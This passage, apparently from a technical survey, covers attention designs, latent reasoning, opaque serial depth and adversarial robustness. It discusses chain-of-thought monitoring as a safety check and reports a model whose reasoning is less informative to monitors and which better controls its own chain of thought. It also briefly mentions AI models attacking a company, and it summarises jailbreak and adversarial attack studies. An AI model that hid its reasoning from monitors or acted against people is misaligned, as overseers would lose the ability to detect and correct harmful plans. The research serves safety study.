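Language models have instead moved towards longer contexts. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), a survey of attention designs, notes that several systems in use accept 128,000 tokens and that context lengths are approaching a million. A model with the whole document in its context can look up any detail, but picking out the right one gets harder as the text grows.

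Part of the reason is arithmetic. In the circuit that closes a string, a token with a score of 8 received 99% of a head's attention when 20 other tokens scored 0. With 128,000 others, its share would be

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 128{,}000} = \frac{2981}{130{,}981} \approx 0.023$$

The head would need a score of about 16.4 to get back to 99%. Training on long texts can teach a model to make sharper distinctions, so this failure is not inevitable. But a head that works on short texts can fail on long ones without any change to its weights, as the bracket-counting circuit did on long lists. Longer contexts can also expose a model to more manipulation, because more of the text may come from people the user has no reason to trust.

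Windowed attention limits each position to the most recent $w$ tokens. With a window of 4,096, the token in the example would get 42% of the attention if it were inside the window. The number of connections in a text of 128,000 tokens would fall by a factor of about 16.

Information from outside the window can still arrive indirectly, because each layer can move it up to $w - 1$ positions forward. With $w = 4096$, 32 layers could carry it about 131,000 positions. But each intermediate position has to pass the information on before it is clear whether it will be useful later. The general topic of a passage will probably survive this better than an exact detail such as a phone number.

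Information can also pass indirectly from window to window across layers, which rules out a proof like PatchGuard's. That proof depends on how much of the input can affect each feature through the whole network, and with 32 layers of windows, almost all of it can. Limiting the network's total range to 17 tokens would guarantee that distant text had no direct effect, but such a model could hardly follow a conversation, and the text it generated could still carry the effects of earlier text forward.

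Some designs drop the growing store of keys and values altogether. Mamba, the best known, keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at each token, roughly as

$$m_t = a_t\, m_{t-1} + b_t\, x_t$$

where $m$ is the memory, $x$ is the current token's vector, and $a$ and $b$ set how much to keep and how much to write. Mamba computes both from the current token. If $a$ were always 0.99, less than 0.01% of a token's trace would remain after 1,000 steps, so the model has to learn what deserves to be kept.

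Training cannot completely remove the limit of a fixed-size memory. Storing a token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so a memory that can reliably hold a million bits can reproduce at most about 64,000 such tokens. Ordinary prose compresses well because it is far more predictable, but account numbers and passwords do not. Standard attention avoids this limit by storing more as the text gets longer.

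Singh scored 21 designs from 1 to 10 on efficiency, on how well they represent relations between tokens, and on interpretability. For the second score, Singh took into account tests in which a model must retrieve a fact hidden in a long text.

| Design | Efficiency | Relations between tokens | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Full attention with FlashAttention | 8 | 10 | 6 |
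| Grouped-query attention | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Longformer (windows plus a few global tokens) | 8 | 7 | 7 |

FlashAttention performs exactly the same calculation as full attention but moves data around the chip more efficiently. It gets the same efficiency score as Longformer without limiting what any position can read, although its compute still grows with the square of the text length. Singh rates Mamba as highly efficient but finds limited evidence that it can retrieve precise details, and considers its components harder to analyse than attention heads.

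These scores are one person's judgement. When Singh varied them randomly by up to a point, about two thirds of the designs typically moved by more than one place in the ranking. Longformer's one-point lead in interpretability therefore means little, especially as that score mainly reflects which tools researchers have already built. The restricted vision transformers are better evidence of how a window affects accuracy, since Xiang and colleagues trained them in the same way as the unrestricted one and found them 4 to 11 points less accurate. However, this result may not apply to long documents, because the models were tested on images and their windows were very small.

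Many newer designs combine full attention with windows or a fixed memory. A few full-attention layers can then look up exact details, while the other layers use less compute. This should recover much of the lost recall, but even one layer of full attention gives every earlier token a direct route to the current position. A designer who wants to guarantee that distant text cannot affect an answer therefore has to leave out full attention and lose the details it could have retrieved.

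## Forcing intermediate reasoning into text

With full attention, a language model can look up anything earlier in its context, but it has only a fixed number of layers to process what it finds. To compute for longer, it has to write intermediate results as text, called a chain of thought, and read them back. This limit is a by-product of the transformer's structure and wasn't designed to make models readable. Developers can remove it by giving the model another way to carry results from one token to the next.

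### Why long computations pass through text

Each layer in a transformer can use what lower layers computed at earlier positions. But what a layer computes can reach lower layers only through the tokens the model writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concludes that any long enough series of reasoning steps must pass through the model's chain of thought.

Suppose a puzzle consists of clues such as "the red key opens the blue box" and "the blue box holds the green key", and each layer can follow one clue. A model with 30 layers could follow 30 clues before writing a token. To follow 100, it would have to write down its progress at least three times. Extra text that doesn't extend the computation should help less, and *Time-for-Accuracy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that longer chains of thought help mainly when they add useful sequential steps.

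A written token can also carry only a little information. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, while a residual stream of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 32,768 bits.

### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure of how much a model can compute without writing anything readable. They represent the computation as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and mark the points where readable text appears. The opaque serial depth is the number of operations on the longest path between marked points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit rules out a lookup table of answers to every possible input.

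Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step of depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so the published figures are upper bounds on its depth. For Gemma 3 1B, the bound is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, or 4,490 at the model's maximum length. For the 27B version, it is 11,662, which is 2.6 times as high for a model with 27 times as many parameters. Scaling an ordinary transformer therefore loosens the limit slowly.

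Recurrent networks pass a hidden memory from each token to the next, so a long computation can continue across many tokens without appearing in the text. The table compares designs with $L = 32$ layers and a width of $D = 4{,}096$ on a text of $T = 65{,}536$ tokens, leaving out constant factors.

| Design | Depth grows as | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | $L(\log_2 T + \log_2 D)$ | 896 |
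| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log_2 D$ | 786,816 |
| Transformer that feeds back 1,000 hidden vectors | $1{,}000 \times L(\log_2 T + \log_2 D)$ | 896,000 |

Doubling the length of the text adds 32 to the first result but roughly doubles the second. Some designs with a memory are less deep. Mamba's updates only multiply and add, so a program can merge neighbouring ones in pairs and process 65,536 of them in about 16 rounds. Mamba's depth is therefore much closer to the transformer's than to that of the recurrent network in the table.

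The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises a block of text over up to 48 steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates its depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate text is readable, and roughly 48 times in the worst case if it is not. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would reduce the second figure to about a third.

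*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for settling such cases before training begins. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, and if the developer has not since added outputs without a human meaning or changed the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. By this rule, opaque serial depth in open-weight models closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years.

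Ordinary reinforcement learning never changes the result, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible in practice. A low depth therefore means that long reasoning has to leave a trace in the text, though people may not be able to follow it.

### Feeding hidden vectors back

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, an early example of a language model that reasons without writing out its steps. The researchers used GPT-2 and, during reasoning, fed the vector from its last layer back in as the next input. They first trained the model on written solutions, then replaced the first written step with these vectors, then the first two, and so on.

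Hao and colleagues tested the method on logic puzzles that require finding a path of up to six steps through a network of statements. The model answered more accurately as it did more of its reasoning in hidden vectors. The version that reasoned in writing often invented links or followed a path to the wrong place. The researchers explain that a hidden vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while a written step commits the model to one. This is an advantage for search, but GPT-2 is a small model and the puzzles suit the method. Above 1 billion parameters, methods that replace written steps with hidden ones have mostly done worse than written reasoning, and the gap widens with model size, although looped designs may be able to close it.

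Later designs differ in what they feed back and when. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), CODI (2025) trains a model's hidden states to match those of a model that writes out its steps. Soft Thinking (2025), according to *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), feeds back a blend of possible tokens. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "left" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "right". *Pretraining LLM with Latent Thoughts* (2025) adds a hidden step before every token during pretraining. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) avoid this extra step by reusing a hidden state from the previous token.

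*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the clearest gains. The model still writes a token at every step, but it combines that token with the previous position's top-layer vector to form the next input. This adds less than 1% to the computation per generated token.

Training is harder when each position has to wait for the top layer of the one before. An ordinary transformer doesn't have this constraint, so it can process every position in a training text at once. The limit on depth makes this possible, and so has helped transformers to scale. Kumar and Isola (2026) note that standard training for recurrent networks has to work through a text in order, and propose a way round this in *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence*. Wang and colleagues run the model over the whole text two or three times, feeding in the vectors from the previous run,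 but only in the last quarter of pretraining.

The table shows results for 1-billion-parameter models after instruction training. The scores are percentages on two mathematics tests and two programming tests.

| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Feedback model, 400 billion, switched off | Feedback model, 400 billion, switched on | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 70.1 |
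| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 40.3 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 |

Switching on the feedback improved all four scores with the same weights. But the extra runs meant that pretraining this model took as much compute as training an ordinary model on 600 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues equate the benefit to having roughly 1.5 times as much training text, so the method would save text, which is valuable if text is scarce, but little or no training compute. The feedback model beat the trillion-token model on both mathematics tests, although its lead on MATH-500 was eight questions.

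The model also often reasoned in fewer tokens, as expected if it no longer had to write down every intermediate result. This effect was weaker after instruction training, perhaps because the training examples came from models that reason in writing. Nobody has shown how large these gains would be in a model hundreds of times bigger.

Wang and colleagues say that feedback adds no asymptotic depth when the model generates text, while Sheffield and colleagues warn that this design could greatly increase opaque depth. Both are right. An ordinary transformer that writes 1,000 tokens can also carry out a computation 1,000 passes long, but the result of each pass has to go through a written token. Feedback doesn't change the total length, but it adds a second path without readable text. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) widens that path by letting layers read the outputs of individual components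 at the previous position.

Looped transformers add hidden depth in a more limited way, by running some of their layers several times on each token. Running 32 layers twice gives about the same depth as 64 layers, with half the parameters. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI used this technique in part of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Extra loops need no extra parameters, so a developer could add depth this way much more easily than by adding layers.

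### Answering from the text alone

A transformer that writes out its reasoning doesn't necessarily use it, because when it answers it can still attend to the question and ignore the text in between. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) prevented this in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. Their model reads a question, writes some reasoning, and then has to answer with only the reasoning in view. As in a concept bottleneck, every answer has to pass through something readable, but here the model composes it freely.

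Training rewards the model for text that makes the correct answer likely:

$$\text{reward} = \ln P(\text{answer} \mid \text{text}) - \ln P_0(\text{answer} \mid \text{text}_0)$$

The second term comes from the original model, using its own text. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the original gives it 0.2, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. A separate penalty discourages text that the original model would be unlikely to write, which helps keep the trained model's writing in ordinary language.

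Viteri and colleagues compared this with the same training when the question stayed visible, using Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Before training | Question visible | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
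| SVAMP (word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Mean | 19.2% | 70.2% | 66.6% |

The large improvements over the first column come mostly from the training, since the model improved just as much with the question visible. The starting scores also look too low to reflect what Llama can do, given that guessing among the four options on MMLU would score 25%.

Removing the question reduced the mean score by 3.6 points, mostly because of MMLU; the average loss on the other four tests was 1.2 points. The model had 150 tokens for its reasoning on MMLU, which may have been too few to carry over a long question and its options. On GSM8K, a variant that left out one part of the training method scored 62.2% with the question removed, so most of the six-point gap there may have causes other than the bound.

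To test whether the text carried the answer, the researchers deleted words, changed characters or cut off one end. On average, accuracy fell 8.9 points further when the question was hidden than when it was visible. The difference was 25 points on ARC-Challenge, but on addition the model with the hidden question lost slightly less accuracy. The larger average drop was to be expected, because a model that can't see the question has only the text to work from.

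A better test is whether other models can use the text. As training went on, Llama's reasoning on GSM8K also raised the probability that Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 assigned to the right answers. GPT-2 is too weak to decode a sophisticated encoding, so the reasoning was probably in plain language. But a text that only stated the right answer would also have passed these tests. Viteri and colleagues claim only that the text is enough to predict the answer, and accept that the model could in principle work out the answer first and add the steps afterwards.

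A model is most likely to rely on its written steps when the computation is too long to do without writing. Before training, Llama listed the 15 numbers it had to add and gave a wrong total. After training, it added them one at a time, wrote each running total, and almost always got the right answer, so it probably used the running totals to compute the sum.

### The case for keeping the limit, and its weak points

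Korbak and colleagues, from several AI companies and research groups, argue that developers should try to preserve this property. The most severe harms an AI system might cause, such as sabotage, probably require planning. Planning takes many steps in sequence, so a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory. Since the model learned language from people, its text should by default mean what it appears to mean. A reader would then have a chance to notice a harmful plan before the model acts.

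Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the reasoning text was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Each step in the argument could fail. Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning, and a short computation needs no text. Gemma 3 27B can do up to 11,662 operations in sequence before it writes a token. Each operation is tiny, such as a single addition, but together they can do a good deal of useful work. Models also often write down reasoning that they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this tendency from cases where a model has to write its reasoning down, because no architectural limit enforces the tendency and training could remove it.

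*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scored chains of thought on whether a reader could follow them and whether they covered the reasoning behind the answer. It concluded that models at the time were typically monitorable on tasks they could not solve without writing out their reasoning.

Results from 2026 are less encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is less informative to monitors than its predecessor's, though it shows no sign of hidden codes. The problem may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, according to the same report. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on controlling its own chain of thought, up from 16.1% for its predecessor. A model with more of this control could leave out more of the reasoning that monitors need to see.

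Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, attributes the decline to greater intelligence rather than the architecture, according to Gizmodo. This fits Pachocki's statement that depth has changed little since GPT-4. If both are right, a model can become harder to monitor while the limit on its depth stays roughly the same. Outsiders can't check this without matched versions of Astra with and without loops.

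*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The text may omit the relevant information, present it unclearly, or state it clearly to a monitor that still draws the wrong conclusion. Limiting depth helps only with omissions, and only when the computation is long. The study found that training models explicitly to be monitorable made their chains of thought more informative, even in models whose monitorability had already declined. It leaves open whether the improvement would survive further training. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* advises against using its own scores as a training target, since a model might learn to raise them without revealing more of its reasoning.

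## Model size, sparsity and robustness in practice

Designers introduced most of the bounds described so far to make networks easier to understand or to reduce the computing resources they need. A bound might also make a network more robust, but networks without such bounds may become more robust as they get larger. The evidence on whether size helps is mixed, and training often matters more.

### Image classifiers of different sizes

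Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers with roughly 20 million to 3 billion parameters. They altered the test images in six broad ways, such as shifting the colours, laying patterns of shapes over them or replacing photographs with artistic versions. None of the attacks used knowledge of the network's internals. The attack success rate is the share of images that a network classified correctly before the change and wrongly after it.

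Averaged over the six kinds of change, success fell as the number of parameters $N$ rose:

$$\text{attack success (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39 \log_{10} N$$

For a network with 25 million parameters (a logarithm of 7.40), the formula gives a success rate of 42%. For 1 billion parameters it gives 21%, so a 40-fold increase in size halves the rate. Each doubling removes about 4 percentage points. The line can't continue indefinitely, since it would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters.

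The models differ in much more than size, and some are far from the line. DINOv2-G, the most robust, has 1.14 billion parameters and a success rate of 10.3%, about half of what the formula predicts. SwinV2-L has 198 million parameters and a rate of 16.8%, compared with a predicted 30%. SwinV2-L is also a bounded network, because it computes attention within small windows of the image. But its training also differs from that of the other models, so the windows may not contribute to its robustness.

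Larger models also tend to get more training data (the correlation in this collection was 0.59), so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together. In the joint formula, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers attack success by 12.5 points, compared with only half a point for a tenfold increase in images.

Data still matters. The formula accounts for the number of images but not their quality. DINOv2, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, slightly outperformed SigLIP models whose training set was about 155 times as large. For a given design of CLIP, another family of image models, more data almost always helped.

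Even the best models were less robust than people. Six volunteers classified images overlaid with shapes and scored above 93% at every strength of the overlay. At the highest strength, the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognised. Zimmerli and colleagues did not test attacks that use a network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. Such attacks are usually far more damaging.

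### Varying size and data separately

Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) had more control over what varied in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*. A dense retrieval model turns a search query and each document into lists of numbers and ranks the documents by how well the lists match. The researchers trained models of many sizes, all under 90 million parameters, on the same data. They then trained the largest on 30,000 to 480,000 pairs of queries and passages. Every run had the same number of training steps, so a larger dataset meant more variety and less repetition.

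Performance on unfamiliar kinds of documents improved smoothly with both model size and data, but data had the larger effect, whereas size mattered more for ordinary searches. This looks like the reverse of the vision result, although the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues added examples of one kind to a model already trained on the language, while the image datasets differed in source and quality.

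Another attack replaced important words in a document with synonyms to raise its ranking. The ordinary models showed a similar overall trend, but the results were too noisy to fit a scaling law. After adversarial training, in which the model learns from examples of attacks, robustness improved at every size and followed a smooth curve. Size probably helps more predictably once a model has been trained to resist the attack.

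Liu and colleagues estimate that improving a leading 7-billion-parameter retrieval model by 10% in both respects would take 175 billion parameters and ten times the data. A model that size would be about 2,000 times larger than the largest one they trained, so the estimate is little more than a guess.

### Language models and small changes in wording

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 on school maths problems before and after making small changes to them. It scores each model by the percentage of problems on which its answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It counts both because a model that solves a problem only after a change in wording is also unstable.

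| Change to the problem | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of 13 kinds of change | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

Increasing the model from 8 to 70 billion parameters made it much more stable, but a further increase to 405 billion did not. There were about 100 problems for each kind of change, so the rise from 4.2 to 5.5 amounts to about 17 problems in 1,300 and could be due to chance.

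Some of the early improvement may have come only from the larger model being better at maths. Suppose a model gets each of two versions of a problem right with the same probability $p$, independently. It will get one version right and the other wrong in a share $2p(1-p)$ of cases. That is 32% if the model is right 80% of the time, and 9.5% if it is right 95% of the time. Real answers aren't independent, but a more accurate model will generally score better on this measure even if it is no less sensitive to wording.

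Negation is harder because it often changes the correct answer. If a problem states that Tom did not give away three apples, a model that repeats the familiar calculation will get it wrong. Two models trained to reason at length, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, scored 7 and 9 on negation, much better than the largest Llama. But DeepSeek R1 was about twice as unstable as Llama when the task was to label the names in a text.

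Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, did not become steadily more robust with size. They took an answer that the reward model had correctly scored below a better one, and made random edits to its letters and words to try to raise its score above the better one's. This succeeded in 86% of attempts against a model with 1 billion parameters, 57% against one with 3 billion and 84% against one with 8 billion. The 3-billion model was also the most robust to two other kinds of word replacement. The largest model started from a different release of Llama, which might account for part of the pattern.

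*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) is more optimistic. It starts from a theorem about a very simplified transformer, then tests 21 real models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contains a few labelled examples, some with the wrong label. The paper measures robustness as the largest share of wrong labels at which accuracy stays above 70%. With eight examples, this share rose from 0.44 to 0.59 as models in the Qwen2.5 family grew from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. With four examples, it fell from 0.60 at 3 billion parameters to 0.57 at 7 billion.

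Across the 21 models, this measure correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on correctly labelled examples. Much of that correlation follows from how the measure is defined. A model that gets 65% right with correct labels is already below the threshold, so it scores about zero even if wrong labels don't change its accuracy.

The highest scores are also puzzling. Zhang and colleagues describe flipping at most half of the labels, so they can't have observed a tolerance of 0.60 directly. If most of the labels in a prompt were wrong, a model that still answered correctly would have to be ignoring them. That is useful when someone has tampered with the examples, but not when a user wants the model to learn an unusual way of labelling.

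### Attackers can use more compute too

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) treats robustness as a contest between an attacker, who can search for longer, and a defender, who can do more adversarial training or use a larger model. According to Zimmerli and colleagues' summary, larger language models were not consistently more robust. For a model of fixed size, extra compute helped the attacker more than the defender. The defender's compute was more effective on larger models, which leaves open the possibility that the defender would eventually gain the advantage at a large enough size.

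Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation it takes to make a language model comply with harmful requests. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. To succeed half the time, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose its wording needed 20 times as much computation against the larger model as against the smaller one. A low-compute attack that reuses ready-made prompts needed only 2.8 times as much.

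Much of the 20-fold increase in the attacker's compute comes from the larger model's size. It has 14 times as many parameters, and the gradient attack must run it repeatedly, using about 14 times as much compute each time. The defender also needs about 14 times as much compute to answer every ordinary query. The larger model was somewhat harder to fool, as the gradient attack's success rate within ten steps fell from 99% to 73%.

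### Robust training at a fixed size

Several experiments hold the size of a network constant and change only its training. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50, one of the least robust classifiers they tested, for three more passes through its training images, with shapes laid over half of the images. It then recognised pictures with such patterns nearly as well as people did, but the improvement did not carry over to patterns in new colours.

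Tamber and colleagues trained several reward models from the same 3-billion-parameter starting model and on the same human preferences. They also trained some of these reward models not to raise an answer's score after random edits. The table shows that experiment alongside the most closely matched comparisons of model size. The last column gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Attack | Attacks that succeeded |
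|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Size, 0.5 to 7 billion | Model family and training method | Ready-made prompts | 99% to 94% |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Size, 0.5 to 7 billion | Model family and training method | Gradient-based | 99% to 73% |
| Tamber and colleagues | Size, 1 to 3 to 8 billion | Family of reward models | Random edits | 86% to 57% to 84% |
| Tamber and colleagues | Strong training on edited text | Starting model, size and preference data | Random edits | 93% to 30% |
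| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Later training stages | An 8-billion-parameter base model | Ready-made prompts | 100% to 50% to 67% to 90% |

Training on edited text made a far bigger difference than any change in size, and the reward model remained about as accurate as before at judging ordinary answers. But the training gave little protection against attacks that swapped in words that fitted the context, whose success rate fell only from 99% to 95%.

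The last row shows one model at successive stages of training after pretraining. Training on example conversations halved the success rate, but two later stages, meant to improve the model in other ways, undid most of that gain. Two models of the same size and design can therefore differ greatly in robustness if they are trained differently after pretraining.

The same is true of models that take both images and text. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, compared three closely related models under attacks on the image. The average score on four tests was 1.0 for the model without adversarial training, 20.1 for the one with a moderate amount and 61.5 for the one with a large amount. This is a looser comparison, because the most robust model also had a different pretraining run. McDonald and colleagues report that size does not explain their results.

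Another way to use compute is to let a model do more work when it answers. In one test, an attacker altered an image to make the model repeat an insult, while the prompt told the model to ignore any text in the image. That instruction made the attack much harder against the most robust model but did not protect the least robust one. A model probably has to make sense of an altered image before it can follow instructions about it, and extra reasoning is of little use until then.

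### What deleting weights does to robustness

A simple calculation shows why sparse weights might help. Suppose one unit adds up 1,000 inputs with weights of 0.03 each, and another adds up 10 inputs with weights of 0.3. An attacker who can change every input by 0.01 can move their outputs by

$$1000 \times 0.03 \times 0.01 = 0.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10 \times 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.03$$

The sparse unit is ten times less sensitive because it has fewer inputs through which small changes can add up. But if the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the two units are equally sensitive, since $\sqrt{1000} \times 0.03$ and $\sqrt{10} \times 0.3$ are both about 0.95. Whether sparsity helps can therefore depend on which changes the attacker is allowed to make. A sparse network may also have larger weights, or lack the backup connections that would have corrected a mistake.

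Early experiments on image classifiers also had mixed results. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo et al., 2018) found that moderately sparse networks resisted attacks better than dense ones, but that very sparse networks became easier to fool. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) found that deleting weights could leave overall accuracy almost unchanged while reducing accuracy much more on rare and unusual images. Average accuracy hides this damage because such images make up so little of a standard test set.

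In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2021) reported that some compressed networks did as well as the larger originals, or better, on images with blur, noise and similar corruption. Compression methods that look for a small subnetwork able to train well by itself produced robust networks, while the more traditional method of deleting weights from a trained network and then retraining it generally did not.

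Comparing a network with its pruned version can't separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of size, because deleting 90% of the weights makes the network sparser and also leaves it with a tenth as many nonzero weights. It would help to add a small dense network with as many nonzero weights as the pruned one. If the pruned network is more robust than the small dense one, the sparse arrangement of its weights has probably helped. If the two are equally robust, the number of nonzero weights is enough to explain the result.

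Mixtures of experts need a similar control. If Mistral Large 4 proved more robust than a dense model with the 49 billion parameters it uses on each token, the cause might be the router or the other 951 billion parameters. Testing a dense model with a trillion parameters would help to separate these explanations, but that model would need about 20 times as much computation per token.

In the bracket-counting task, weight sparsity gave no protection against long lists.

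### The k-winners-take-all defence

Sparse activations once seemed to offer robustness with almost no loss of accuracy. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposed replacing the usual activation function in an image classifier with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. The designer sets $k$ as a fraction of the layer's outputs, so a fraction of 0.1 would keep 100 outputs out of 1,000.

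The rule makes the network's output jump. Suppose a layer has two outputs, 1.00 and 0.99, and keeps only the larger, so the next layer receives (1.00, 0). If a tiny change in the image raises the second output to 1.01, the next layer receives (0, 1.01). With an ordinary ReLU, what it receives would have changed only from (1.00, 0.99) to (1.00, 1.01). In a deep network, these jumps break the output into a huge number of small, disconnected pieces.

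Standard attacks use gradients to calculate how the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel, take a small step in the most damaging direction, and repeat. In a network whose output is full of jumps, the gradient describes only the small piece around the current image, so it gives almost no guidance toward a damaging change. The designers intended this, and the network held up well against several standard attacks.

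*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke 13 defences, including this one. Earlier researchers had argued that hiding gradients from an attacker does not make a network robust, and this defence had seemed to be a counterexample. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a review of defences, the successful attack took more steps, up to 400, and used averaging to estimate the gradient better.

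A simplified example shows why averaging works. Imagine that an attacker wants to lower the score of the correct class by changing one number, $x$. As $x$ increases, the score falls by 0.01 over each interval of 0.01, then jumps up by 0.02. The gradient is −1 almost everywhere, which suggests increasing $x$. But the score gains 0.01 over each interval once the jump is included, so increasing $x$ is a mistake. If the attacker compares two points 0.2 apart, the score differs by 0.2, and

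$$\frac{0.2}{0.2} = +1$$

The attacker now knows to decrease $x$. With thousands of pixels, the attacker has to sample many nearby images and average the results, which is slower but works the same way. The damaging changes still existed, and the defence had only made them harder to find with one kind of search. Sparse activation may even have made the network more sensitive, since a tiny change in the input can cause a large jump.

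### How a weak test makes a network look robust

The k-winners-take-all network did well in its first tests because they used attacks that were bound to fail against its design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends adaptive attacks, which testers design after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. It also recommends running many attacks and counting the most successful one for each image. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on only the first of two images, and another fools it on only the second. The classifier is 50% accurate against either attack alone, but 0% accurate against an attacker who can choose between them for each image.

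Searching too little has a similar effect. Tamber and colleagues tested two retrieval models, an ordinary one and one trained on random edits. They first used a limited search, then one that could try about 16 times as many edited versions of each text.

| Retrieval model | Limited search | Stronger search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72% | 99.7% |
| Training on random edits | 9% | 78% |

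Training seems to have prevented most attacks when the search is limited, but most still succeed with the stronger search. Training did help against the stronger search, raising the average number of edits from 63 to 263. Reporting how much work each attack took therefore gives a more accurate picture than reporting only the success rate at a single budget.

Attacks that use more information about a model aren't always more dangerous. Against a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the gradient-based attack that Ehghaghi and colleagues used succeeded 36% of the time within ten steps, while the ready-made prompts succeeded 86% of the time. Testing with only the gradient-based attack would have made the model seem safer than it was.

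Weight-sparse transformers, the ParityTransformer and mixtures of experts also select the largest values and discard the rest. Each of these rules can make the output jump when two scores are nearly tied, which can hide gradients even though the designers did not intend it. If one of these models appears unusually robust to a gradient-based attack, testers should repeat the test with averaged gradients and with attacks that don't use gradients before attributing the robustness to the bound.

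## Limiting sensitivity to small input changes

Keeping only the largest activations can make a network's output jump when its input barely changes. A designer can instead cap how quickly the output changes, by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant. This is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. If a function $F$ has the constant $L$, then

$$\lVert F(x) - F(x') \rVert \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

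for every pair of inputs, where the bars mean Euclidean length. A function that doubles a number has a constant of 2. The square root has no finite constant, because its graph becomes infinitely steep near zero.

Each layer can magnify a change that earlier layers have already magnified, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the whole network's constant. The constant of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector, and ReLU has a constant of 1. Ten layers that each have a constant of 2 can therefore magnify a change by a factor of at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

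The true constant may be much lower than the bound. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. The bound is 2 × 2 = 4, but together the layers return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Computing the exact constant of a large network is intractable in general, so designers work with upper bounds.

### From a sensitivity limit to a certificate

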